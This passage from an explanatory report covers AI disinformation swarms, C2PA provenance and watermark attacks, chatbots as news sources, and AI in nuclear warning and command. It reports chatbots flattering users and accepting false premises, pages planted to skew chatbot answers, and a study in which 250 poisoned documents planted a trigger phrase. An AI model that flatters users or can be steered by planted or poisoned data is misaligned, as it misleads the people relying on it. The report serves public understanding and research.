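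An operation would begin by creating personas. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which concerns Africa, lists cues that could make an invented person look like a member of a particular community, including names, accents, religious symbols and political memories. The AI agents would map who talks to whom on a network and join receptive communities. They would then build credibility through ordinary conversation, perhaps for months, before pushing any message.

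Next they would imitate consensus. Many accounts would express the same view in different words and like one another's posts, so that separate groups seemed to support it. Suppose the rumour has a prior probability of 10 per cent and each independent person is twice as likely to repeat it if it is true. Hearing it from five such people should raise a reader's belief to 78 per cent. If the five are personas of one operator who would have spread the rumour anyway, belief should stay at 10 per cent, but the reader has no way of knowing that.

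Finally, the swarm would adapt by answering critics, testing many versions of a message and spreading the ones that did best. Platforms usually catch coordinated accounts by their similar behavior, so personas with their own habits and posting times would be harder to catch this way.

Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy conditional, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still presented infiltration as "a plausible scenario" in October 2026. The developments they can document are more modest. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets now influence public debate. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, copies articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, apparently to get them into the training data of language models. The best-measured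 and least alarming operation is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the material it posted, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

That operation relied on human staff, who were slower and more expensive than AI agents would be, so its failure is only limited reassurance. But a swarm would still have to reach people outside the small group who already read such material. The article also points out that users might retreat to private groups or rely more on accountable news outlets. Platforms would have a reason to act before too many users left.

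Exposing a swarm might not defeat it either. Once people know that fake crowds exist, they can dismiss a real protest movement as bots, and that may be enough for the swarm's operator.

### Signatures and watermarks

When inspection can't show whether a file is genuine, the file can still carry a record of its origin. The main standard for these provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. In a report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues describe how the standard works and where it fails.

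A camera or AI tool writes a manifest, a record of how it made or edited a file. The manifest includes a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The tool then signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. Verification fails if anyone has changed the file or the manifest since signing.

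A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed, but the content may still be false because a signer can put a false statement in the manifest. An attacker might also steal a signing certificate from a poorly protected device and use it to sign an AI image as a photograph. Young and colleagues therefore don't think ordinary offline cameras can give high confidence unless they keep their keys in specially protected hardware.

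Attackers can also make a real photograph look fake by changing a trivial detail with an AI editing tool. The edited file's provenance manifest then truthfully records the use of AI, and a website that displays only an "AI-modified" label discredits a genuine picture. Showing the original next to the edited region would largely solve this, but platforms display provenance in very different ways.

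The simplest attack is to remove the manifest, and some platforms remove it without any bad intent. A watermark helps because it is part of the content itself, made of slight changes to pixels or sound that a decoder can read but people don't notice. It can carry an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. The software can then compare hashes as before, and a match is as reliable as if the manifest had never been removed.

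A watermark alone is weaker evidence than a signature. It can survive editing, so it can't show that the file is an exact copy of the original, and skilled attackers can remove it with little loss of quality. Young and colleagues therefore reject the requirement in some labelling laws that marks be nearly impossible to remove, which they consider technically infeasible. Anyone running an open-source generator can also leave the watermark out.

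Most files today have neither a manifest nor a readable watermark, so the lack of a signature on a file is weak evidence that it is fake. Suppose one genuine video in ten carries a valid signature and no fake does. In the example with cheap fakes, the unsigned videos would then include 45 of the 50 genuine ones and all 180 fakes. An unsigned video would have a 20 per cent chance of being genuine, only slightly below the 22 per cent for all videos.

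If 95 per cent of genuine videos had signatures, the chance that an unsigned video was genuine would fall to about 1 per cent. A missing signature would then be strong evidence of fakery, which would harm anyone who had filmed a real atrocity on an old phone without signing software. Young and colleagues warn that the public may come to distrust legitimate recordings that lack provenance.

### Trust in sources

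Sceptics reply that trust in sources has always mattered more than trust in pixels. People have always been able to type false quotations, and readers believe a quotation in a newspaper because of the newspaper's reputation. In the example, readers' confidence should depend on how often fakes get through the particular source they are using. If a careful newspaper publishes fake footage in only 1 per cent of false cases, its readers can still be 85 per cent sure, however many fakes circulate elsewhere. Signatures depend on the same kind of trust, since they are only as credible as the signer.

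Experiments support part of this reply. In *Beyond Credibility*, a study with 802 participants, a crudely edited video and a deepfake both misled people about what a politician had said, even though participants rated both low in credibility. Sophisticated AI was evidently not necessary to mislead them. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that journalists' fact checks reduced the damage from fake scandal videos.

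But Dan also found that fake videos hurt politicians' reputations while fake text alone did not, and in the American experiments false denials worked against text but not against real video. The video itself clearly had some effect, perhaps partly because Schiff and colleagues had cropped out the news banners, leaving viewers little else to go by. This resembles watching a clip forwarded on a phone more than reading a newspaper.

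The reply also depends on there being sources that people trust, but in four of the American experiments only 23 to 33 per cent of the participants who saw no claim of misinformation said they trusted the media. Checking also takes time, which a government in a military crisis may not have. A newsroom that receives a video from a stranger can't rely on the sender's reputation. It faces the same mixture of 50 genuine videos and 180 fakes as everybody else, though it has forensic tools and can call people who were there.

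## What happens when people learn about the world through AI?

When people learn about the world through AI, they usually get a quick and often correct answer, but the software chooses the sources for them. Judging which sources to trust is the main protection against fabricated evidence, and this is harder when the reader sees only a summary.

A chatbot typically answers a question about the news by searching the web, selecting a few of the pages it finds and summarizing them. The summary may also draw on what the chatbot learned in training. Errors or bias can enter at any step. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, complains that this process hides bylines and editorial principles. Readers use both to decide whom to believe.

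Surveys in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States show how quickly the habit has spread.

| Used AI in the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The 2026 survey also covered Australia, Finland and Norway, for a total of 18,921 people, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Many people see AI answers without seeking them out. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57 per cent had come across one in a search engine in the past week. Among those who used AI for news, 72 per cent trusted the answers. Sixty-four per cent used AI because it was faster and easier, and only 21 per cent because it was more reliable than other sources.

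Few people depend on AI for news so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10 per cent across the countries surveyed, up from 7 per cent in 2025, and only 1 per cent of people call AI their main source. A survey by the British regulator Ofcom found a higher figure, one in five Britons (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026), so the estimate may depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a smaller group of 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked about links, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent, a little under half of those users, said they often or always clicked through to the original source.

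### Wrong answers

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the others. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as fact, and its link led to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

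The 45 per cent figure includes answers with correct facts but poor links, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, and they didn't rate ordinary news articles by the same standard. Still, the pattern of errors would be worrying in an emergency, because the assistants did worst when events were moving quickly. Leaving sourcing aside, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5 per cent of questions.

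The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. In the BBC's own part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The EBU was still citing its 2025 results in July 2026. A Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results, according to *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026).

Chatbots look more reliable when they are tested on single facts. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages during February 2026. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90 per cent right, while GPT-5 scored 85 per cent and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69 per cent. These scores are not comparable with the EBU's, because each question tested one fact rather than a whole answer.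 When the team removed the answer options, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent for the best systems and by 16 to 17 per cent on average.

More than 70 per cent of the errors came from finding the wrong page or missing the right one. This helps explain why accuracy was only 79 per cent in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The BBC is easy for search tools to find, so chatbots would probably do worse on events that only a small local paper had covered.

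### Flattery

A user's question may contain a mistake, and the model may accept it. When Suzgun and colleagues added false details to their questions, models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on sound questions scored 19 to 70 per cent. The worst model accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, makes this kind of error more likely. Models are sycophantic partly because developers train them on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right.

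Suppose a user thinks a rumour is 60 per cent likely to be true and asks a chatbot about it. A candid chatbot would agree 90 per cent of the time if the rumour were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, so its agreement should raise the user's belief to 87 per cent. A flattering chatbot would also agree 90 per cent of the time if the rumour were true, but 80 per cent of the time if it were false, so its agreement should raise the user's belief only to 63 per cent. A user who mistakes the flattering chatbot for a candid one would end up 87 per cent confident when only 63 per cent is justified.

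Experiments show this kind of overconfidence. Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, and that participants preferred these chatbots to ones that challenged them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered personal conflicts in which most outside observers would think they were wrong. Those who received flattering responses rated themselves as more in the right than those who received responses that matched the observers' view. The effect was about half as large when people discussed a real conflict of their own as when they read about an imaginary one.

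Friends and relatives could correct some of this by disagreeing, but flattery from chatbots may weaken that check too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people and suggests that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their human relationships. The studies concern personal dilemmas, so they are only suggestive about politics or news.

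### Planted sources

Someone can mislead a chatbot's users by publishing pages for it to find, without having access to the chatbot itself. These pages can influence the chatbot through its training data, which takes months, or through live search, which may take only hours. The method works best on obscure topics, because when only a few pages address a question, the chatbot has nothing better to cite.

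The pro-Kremlin Pravda network appears to be an attempt to plant false claims in chatbots' answers, but researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, which they repeated in about a third of their answers. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that only 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited the network. The study attributed this more to a shortage of good sources on those subjects than to deliberate manipulation. The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard chose claims that it already knew the network had spread. Planted pages can evidently affect chatbots' answers, but neither test shows how many ordinary users see those answers.

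Training data is harder to test. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Making a model repeat a false story as fact in ordinary conversation may be much harder.

### Control by a few suppliers

A company that runs a popular assistant can change the model or its instructions directly, so it doesn't need to plant anything. In the nine countries of the 2026 survey, ChatGPT reaches 34 per cent of people each week, Gemini 24 per cent and Claude 7 per cent. A single change to one of the largest systems can therefore alter what a large part of the public reads. Each user sees only a private conversation, so such a change may be harder to notice than a slanted newspaper story, which rival papers can read.

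In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the replies were clumsy, and a subtler slant might have lasted much longer. Governments can also set rules for what chatbots say. China's 2023 regulations require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

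Competition between chatbots gives users some protection. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots asked about the same events relied on noticeably different sources, so a user who consults two has some chance of spotting a problem in one. But few people will ask two chatbots the same question, and competition doesn't help where a government controls every permitted system.

### When models learn from their own users

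The four problems so far concern how models affect their users. Users also affect models, because developers train new models on what people write and on the answers they prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could lock a whole population into a false belief.

Suppose many users tell a chatbot that a certain diet works. The developer trains the next version on their conversations, and that version tells them the diet works. They treat this as a second opinion, although much of it repeats their own. They grow more confident, and the developer trains the following version on conversations that reflect that confidence.

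Qiu's team turned this into a mathematical model. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and learns the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means full trust and a weight of 0 means none. The group fails to converge on the truth if

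(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on a round trip from the AI to the people and back. If it is below 1, this feedback fades and new measurements eventually correct any mistake. If it is above 1, the feedback grows until new measurements hardly count. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1. In numerical tests, groups approached the truth when the factor was 0.9, while all 15 groups settled on a wrong number when it was 1.1.

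The result is less alarming than it sounds. Any number other than the exact truth counts as wrong in this model, so a group that ends up wrong could still be nearly right if its early measurements happened to be good. The model also assumes that people never talk to one another or realise that the AI's opinion contains their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give less weight to each opinion in a large group, and that fact-checking could work against lock-in.

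They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public. Each held an opinion on one of four contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own opinions. The opinions started spread out, but after 200 rounds they had clustered near one extreme. The team got the same result in eight runs. However, the team told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no outside evidence that could have changed their opinions.

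The team analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 real users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related these were, focusing on the 2.5 per cent most connected with morality, politics or religion. If models trained on newer human data were narrowing people's ideas, the trend in diversity should bend downwards when a new version arrived.

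On the main measure, the diversity of concepts in users' messages fell at all three version changes the team could test. Longer trends conflicted, with diversity falling among users of GPT-4 but rising among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of diversity declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The team does not know why the drops occurred. People may simply have used new versions for different tasks, and what someone types to a chatbot is an imperfect guide to what they believe. The data justify running a proper experiment but do not prove that lock-in has begun.

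### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality in models trained on the output of other models. It can happen without anyone changing their mind, and it isn't necessary for lock-in.

Suppose a model learns the spread of human heights from 100 people and generates 100 invented heights, from which the next model learns, and so on. Very tall and very short people tend to be missing from small samples. If each model copies the variance (a measure of spread) of its sample, the variance shrinks by an average of 1 per cent per generation. After 100 generations, about 37 per cent of the original variance is left. If half of every sample comes from real people, the variance instead levels off at about 98 or 99 per cent of the original.

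Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated collapse in language models in a 2024 *Nature* paper. That year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that it occurred when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when developers added the synthetic data to the human data. However, theoretical results from Dohmatob and colleagues in *Strong Model Collapse* suggest that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Mixing in human data therefore seems to prevent runaway decline, but not every loss of quality.

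Purely human data may also become harder to find. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 per cent of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, usually without disclosure. Text written by humans can prevent model collapse, but it does nothing about lock-in if the writers got their opinions from a chatbot.

### Discoveries that outrun checking

More capable AI could cause trouble even when it is right, by making discoveries faster than people can check them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a century of progress compressed into a decade. Each year would then bring as many discoveries as ten years do now. If scientists could still check only one year's worth at today's rate, nine tenths would go unchecked.

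People already believe most of science without checking it. Hardly anyone has verified that the Earth orbits the Sun, but this does no harm because specialists have verified it and could expose a mistake. The difficulty begins when AI produces more claims than specialists can check. They could then check a random sample. If they examine 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the claims are wrong, whether there are ten thousand or ten million. This works only if they can judge each sampled claim correctly. The sample could also miss a rare but serious error, such as one about a new virus, that matters more than thousands of correct results.

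Some discoveries are easier to trust because anyone can test the result. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and people can measure whether a battery holds its charge. Claims about history, morality or the long-run effects of a policy can't be tested this way. A forecasting system can earn trust through its record, but people wouldn't have time to build that record if change were very fast. Some people would probably accept all of the AI's claims while others rejected them all.

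### How AI could improve shared knowledge

Chatbots may be better than the sources they replace. According to ECO, users of generative AI report a much larger fall in their use of search engines (a net 13 percentage points) than of news sites (3 points). Someone who asks a chatbot instead of reading the first few search results may lose little. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free.

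Correcting false beliefs is among the best-supported benefits, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. But in 2024 DeVerna and colleagues reported that a language model used to fact-check headlines correctly identified most false ones without making people better overall at telling true from false. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. They used a 2023 model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people would still need to know when to overrule them.

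AI can also help people make forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that people who consulted an advanced language model predicted 24 to 28 per cent more accurately than people with a weaker assistant. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking the question through with a partner rather than from good advice.

AI can also mediate between people who disagree. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, takes written opinions from a small group and drafts many statements that the members might jointly endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system presents those likely to win the widest support. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

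In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiments don't show that AI can outperform a professional mediator. The AI also looked for common ground and did not check facts, so a group could agree more and still be wrong. In an epidemic, that would be worse than a well-informed argument.

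Whether AI improves shared knowledge depends on conditions that developers and the public can influence. Chatbots have to base their agreement on the evidence rather than on who is asking, or that agreement gives users no new information. Answers need links to sources that support them, and enough people have to check those sources to find the errors. The public also needs several independent AI suppliers, because everyone would otherwise share one company's mistakes.

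Developers must also keep training models on observations that don't come from earlier models. Much of that material comes from reporters and scientists, who need an income. The Financial Times has said its traffic from search fell by 25 to 30 per cent, and the EBU and BBC fear that AI answers are diverting readers from publishers. If local newspapers close for lack of readers, a chatbot asked about a flood in their area will find fewer reports, and anyone planting a false story about the flood will face less competition.

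## What does AI change inside nuclear warning and command?

AI changes nuclear warning and command mainly by selecting and interpreting the information that leaders rely on. Almost no specialist wants AI to launch nuclear weapons on its own, but specialists disagree about its role in earlier steps, where a mistaken analysis could persuade a human to order a launch.

### From sensor to launch order

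If a missile takes off towards the United States, satellites detect the heat of its engines and ground radars track its flight. Software processes the readings, and officers judge whether they show an attack. If the officers think so, they alert senior commanders and the president, who decides whether to retaliate. The military then sends any launch order to missile crews, submarines and bombers by landline and radio.

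The Federation of American Scientists reports that participants at its February 2026 meeting sorted the possible uses of AI into eight categories. States keep their command systems secret, so the last column of this table combines official statements with the judgments of outside specialists.

| Category | What AI could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate explosions and the ageing of warheads | Proposed |
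| Situation monitoring | Analyse images, combine warning data | In use for images, proposed for warning |
| Decision-making | Find information, compare options | Planned by US Strategic Command |
| Planning | Help choose targets, draft plans | In use for images behind targeting, otherwise proposed |
| Communications | Route messages around damaged links | Proposed |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict faults | Probably in use, by inference |
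| Force management | Organise training and logistics | Proposed |
| Force direction | Transmit orders, reassign weapons | Proposed, though the US and China reject launch by AI alone |

The United States has the clearest official plan. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Russia's public position is more cautious. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, the head of Russia's missile forces called replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical" and said his forces had not fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine tasks. China is building a layered network of warning sensors, but SIPRI has not found AI directly associated with it.

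Specialists disagree about whether AI is already inside NC3. Participants at the 2026 meeting said some components already had it, but Shanahan had written five months earlier that there was no evidence any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. They may mean different things, since a program that predicts when a radio will fail could count as part of NC3 without handling warnings. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but say that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

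AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about a rival's submarines, and a second might use the summary to judge whether the rival is preparing for war. When that judgment reaches the president, it may be that nobody in the room knows AI contributed to it. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

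AI could enter the president's decision-making in small steps. American presidents have a binder of reference material, the Black Book, to help them decide quickly. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who wrote a paper for the 2026 meeting, imagines first putting the same pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then software that predicts what the president wants to know, and finally software that recommends a course of action. Long thinks each step would probably add risk, even though each sounds reasonable.

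### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

A nuclear warning system looks for an event that almost never happens. If it checked its sensors once a second and wrongly reported an attack once in a million checks, it would raise about 32 false alarms over the 31,536,000 seconds in a year. If a real attack came once a century and the system never missed one, there would still be about 3,150 false alarms for every true one.

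To limit false alarms to one a century, the system could make only one error in about 3.2 billion checks. Engineers would have trouble proving that it was this reliable, because they would need to run it for 300 years without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident.

A second kind of sensor makes false alarms much rarer. If satellites and radars each check once a second and err once in a million checks, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same second only about once in 32,000 years. The United States requires two independent sensing methods to confirm an attack, a principle it calls dual phenomenology. But if one satellite error in a thousand also causes a radar error, the interval falls to about 32 years. An AI program that merges both sets of data into one verdict could create such a link, because a flaw in the program would affect how it interpreted both.

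In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. Using two systems would help only if they made different mistakes. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) also lists the danger of AI becoming a single point of failure as one of three factors that determine the risk, along with the role of humans and the balance between attack and defence.

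Testing is harder because there is little relevant data. Past missile launches give AI many examples of what a launch looks like, and Long expects it to be good at comparing new sensor readings with them. He judges the added risk of an AI false alarm to be modest, since the existing warning system is already highly automated. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, and a model has few nuclear crises to learn from about how leaders behave. Developers can simulate both, but the model then learns their assumptions about how an attack would look.

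The Soviet Union made a mistake of this kind with VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears of American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during NATO's Able Archer exercise.

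An enemy can also cause errors deliberately, by feeding false signals to sensors or corrupting a model's training data. The earlier arithmetic doesn't apply to these errors, because a system that fails once in a million ordinary checks may fail every time against someone who has found its weakness. The enemy could cause a false alarm or hide a real attack.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

In November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. The scenario was designed to look like a real attack, so the computers' picture was detailed and realistic. Officers judged the alarm false within minutes because they could check the satellites and radars separately, and these showed no missiles.

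In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted the warning because a real first strike would probably involve many more missiles and because ground radars had detected none. Depp and Scharre write that he reported a malfunction, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command. In both accounts, his doubt kept the false alarm from being reported to Soviet leaders as an attack.

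Petrov could doubt the warning because he knew how many missiles the system had reported and that the radars had not detected them. Software that gave him only a verdict, such as "attack, 99 per cent", would have hidden both clues. A better system might have taken the same clues into account and not raised the alarm, but its designers would have had to think of them in advance.

### Automation bias and lost time

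Automation bias makes operators less likely to doubt a machine's output. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries with human operators shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The operators did not fully understand the highly automated system they were supervising and were not effectively in control of it. Depp and Scharre argue that people who passively watch a machine for hours cannot be relied on to notice when it goes wrong. Nuclear warning is an extreme case, because an officer might serve for years without seeing a real attack.

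The wording of a report also matters. If software detects that a rival is fuelling a missile but reports "preparing to launch" instead of "fuelling", the report already contains a conclusion, and the analyst may be less likely to look for more evidence.

Questioning a warning also takes time, and there may be very little of it. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. No committee can deliberate that quickly, so a state in this position has a strong incentive to automate the assessment. SIPRI infers the same about Pakistan, though Pakistan has not announced a policy of automating such assessments.

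AI could give a leader more time to decide by analysing warnings faster. If AI cuts the analysis from six minutes to two, the leader gains four minutes. But the gain disappears if the military plans around the faster system and expects a decision four minutes sooner. One panellist at the 2026 meeting argued that slowness itself can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. Officials can protect that time by setting a minimum period for deliberation where the weapons would survive a delay. This is harder if they rely on launch on warning.

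### Cyberattacks on command systems

A cyberattack on NC3 could make a first strike more attractive to either side. If an attacker could block a rival's launch orders, it would expect less retaliation. If the rival found intruders in its network, it might launch while its orders could still get through.

In the earlier example of crisis stability, discovering an intruder in the network could push a leader's estimate of the chance of attack above the threshold for striking first. The intruder may only have been spying, or may belong to a third country that hopes to start a war, but investigators may not be able to work out the intruder's purpose from the code in time. An ordinary computer fault during a crisis could have the same effect if it looked like sabotage.

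A 2013 Pentagon review found American military systems vulnerable to cyberattack, as former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and two co-authors note in the foreword to a study by Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility showed that disconnecting a system from the internet does not fully protect it. But the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses that covert control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is hard to gain. An attack is more likely to confuse the people who run the system than to give someone else the launch codes.

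The best experimental evidence gives less support to the fear of panicked early use. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players and found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive for pre-emption. Players who could attack the other side's command system were a greater worry. Many of them did attack it, and in one scenario 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the players included military officers, government officials and academics with relevant experience, but no lives depended on their decisions.

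*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that much of the writing on this subject rests on unfounded hypotheses about what cyber weapons can do and how leaders would respond. AI adds to the uncertainty because it can help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses. A state becomes safer if it finds and repairs its own weaknesses first, but its rival can't see the repairs and may still believe an attack would work.

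### Are automated threats more credible?

A state might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. If a leader threatens to use nuclear weapons over a limited war, the rival may reasonably suspect a bluff, since carrying out the threat could destroy both countries. A machine programmed to launch whenever the rival crosses a line would do so despite that risk. Automating launch is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

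The Soviet Union built a partial version known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once leaders had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, so that leaders who received an uncertain warning would not feel they had to launch at once. Senior Russian officials said in 2011 that it was combat ready and in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

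Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes an aggressive threat more effective. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected either action.

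In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. Under that threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent when he kept control. A second experiment with about 1,060 people left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was too small to distinguish from chance.

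In the third experiment, 117 members of the British Parliament considered both explicit threats and a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons.

| Members of Parliament | Vague warning | Putin decides | AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effect of the threat on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated risk of accidental use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

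The politicians found the automated threat no more believable, but were about 9 percentage points less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. All participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would find this much harder to establish, and if a rival doubts that the system exists, the system adds danger without making the threat more credible.

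Automating a nuclear threat can make it more effective as a deterrent and still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose a rival defies a human leader's threat half the time, and the leader carries it out in one in ten of those cases. The chance of nuclear use is then 5 per cent. If an automated system always launches when defied, and the rival therefore defies it only 40 per cent of the time, the chance of nuclear use rises to 40 per cent, even if the system never makes a mistake. Automation would be as safe as the human leader only if it cut defiance to 5 per cent, and false alarms would add to the risk.

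Schwartz and Horowitz warn that their results are no reason to adopt such systems. A leader who cares most about winning the present crisis may still be strongly tempted to adopt them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress influence how much risk countries will accept when they bring AI into the nuclear domain. Long suggests that a ruler who trusts neither the army nor any successor might also want an AI copy of his own judgment to retaliate after his death.

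### Where to draw the line

The case for AI in this field is strongest for tasks where it could give leaders better information or make retaliation more secure. A filter that correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the 32 yearly false alarms in the example would leave about one every three years. It would also have to avoid dismissing real attacks, which matters most to states that rely on launch on warning. A country with submarines that can survive an attack can tolerate a filter that sometimes misses one, because it could still retaliate.

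AI could also restore communications after an attack by finding routes that still work. If leaders trust that their orders will get through, they have less reason to launch early. Using AI to predict faults and organise spare parts carries less risk, because mechanics can usually check its advice before acting on it.

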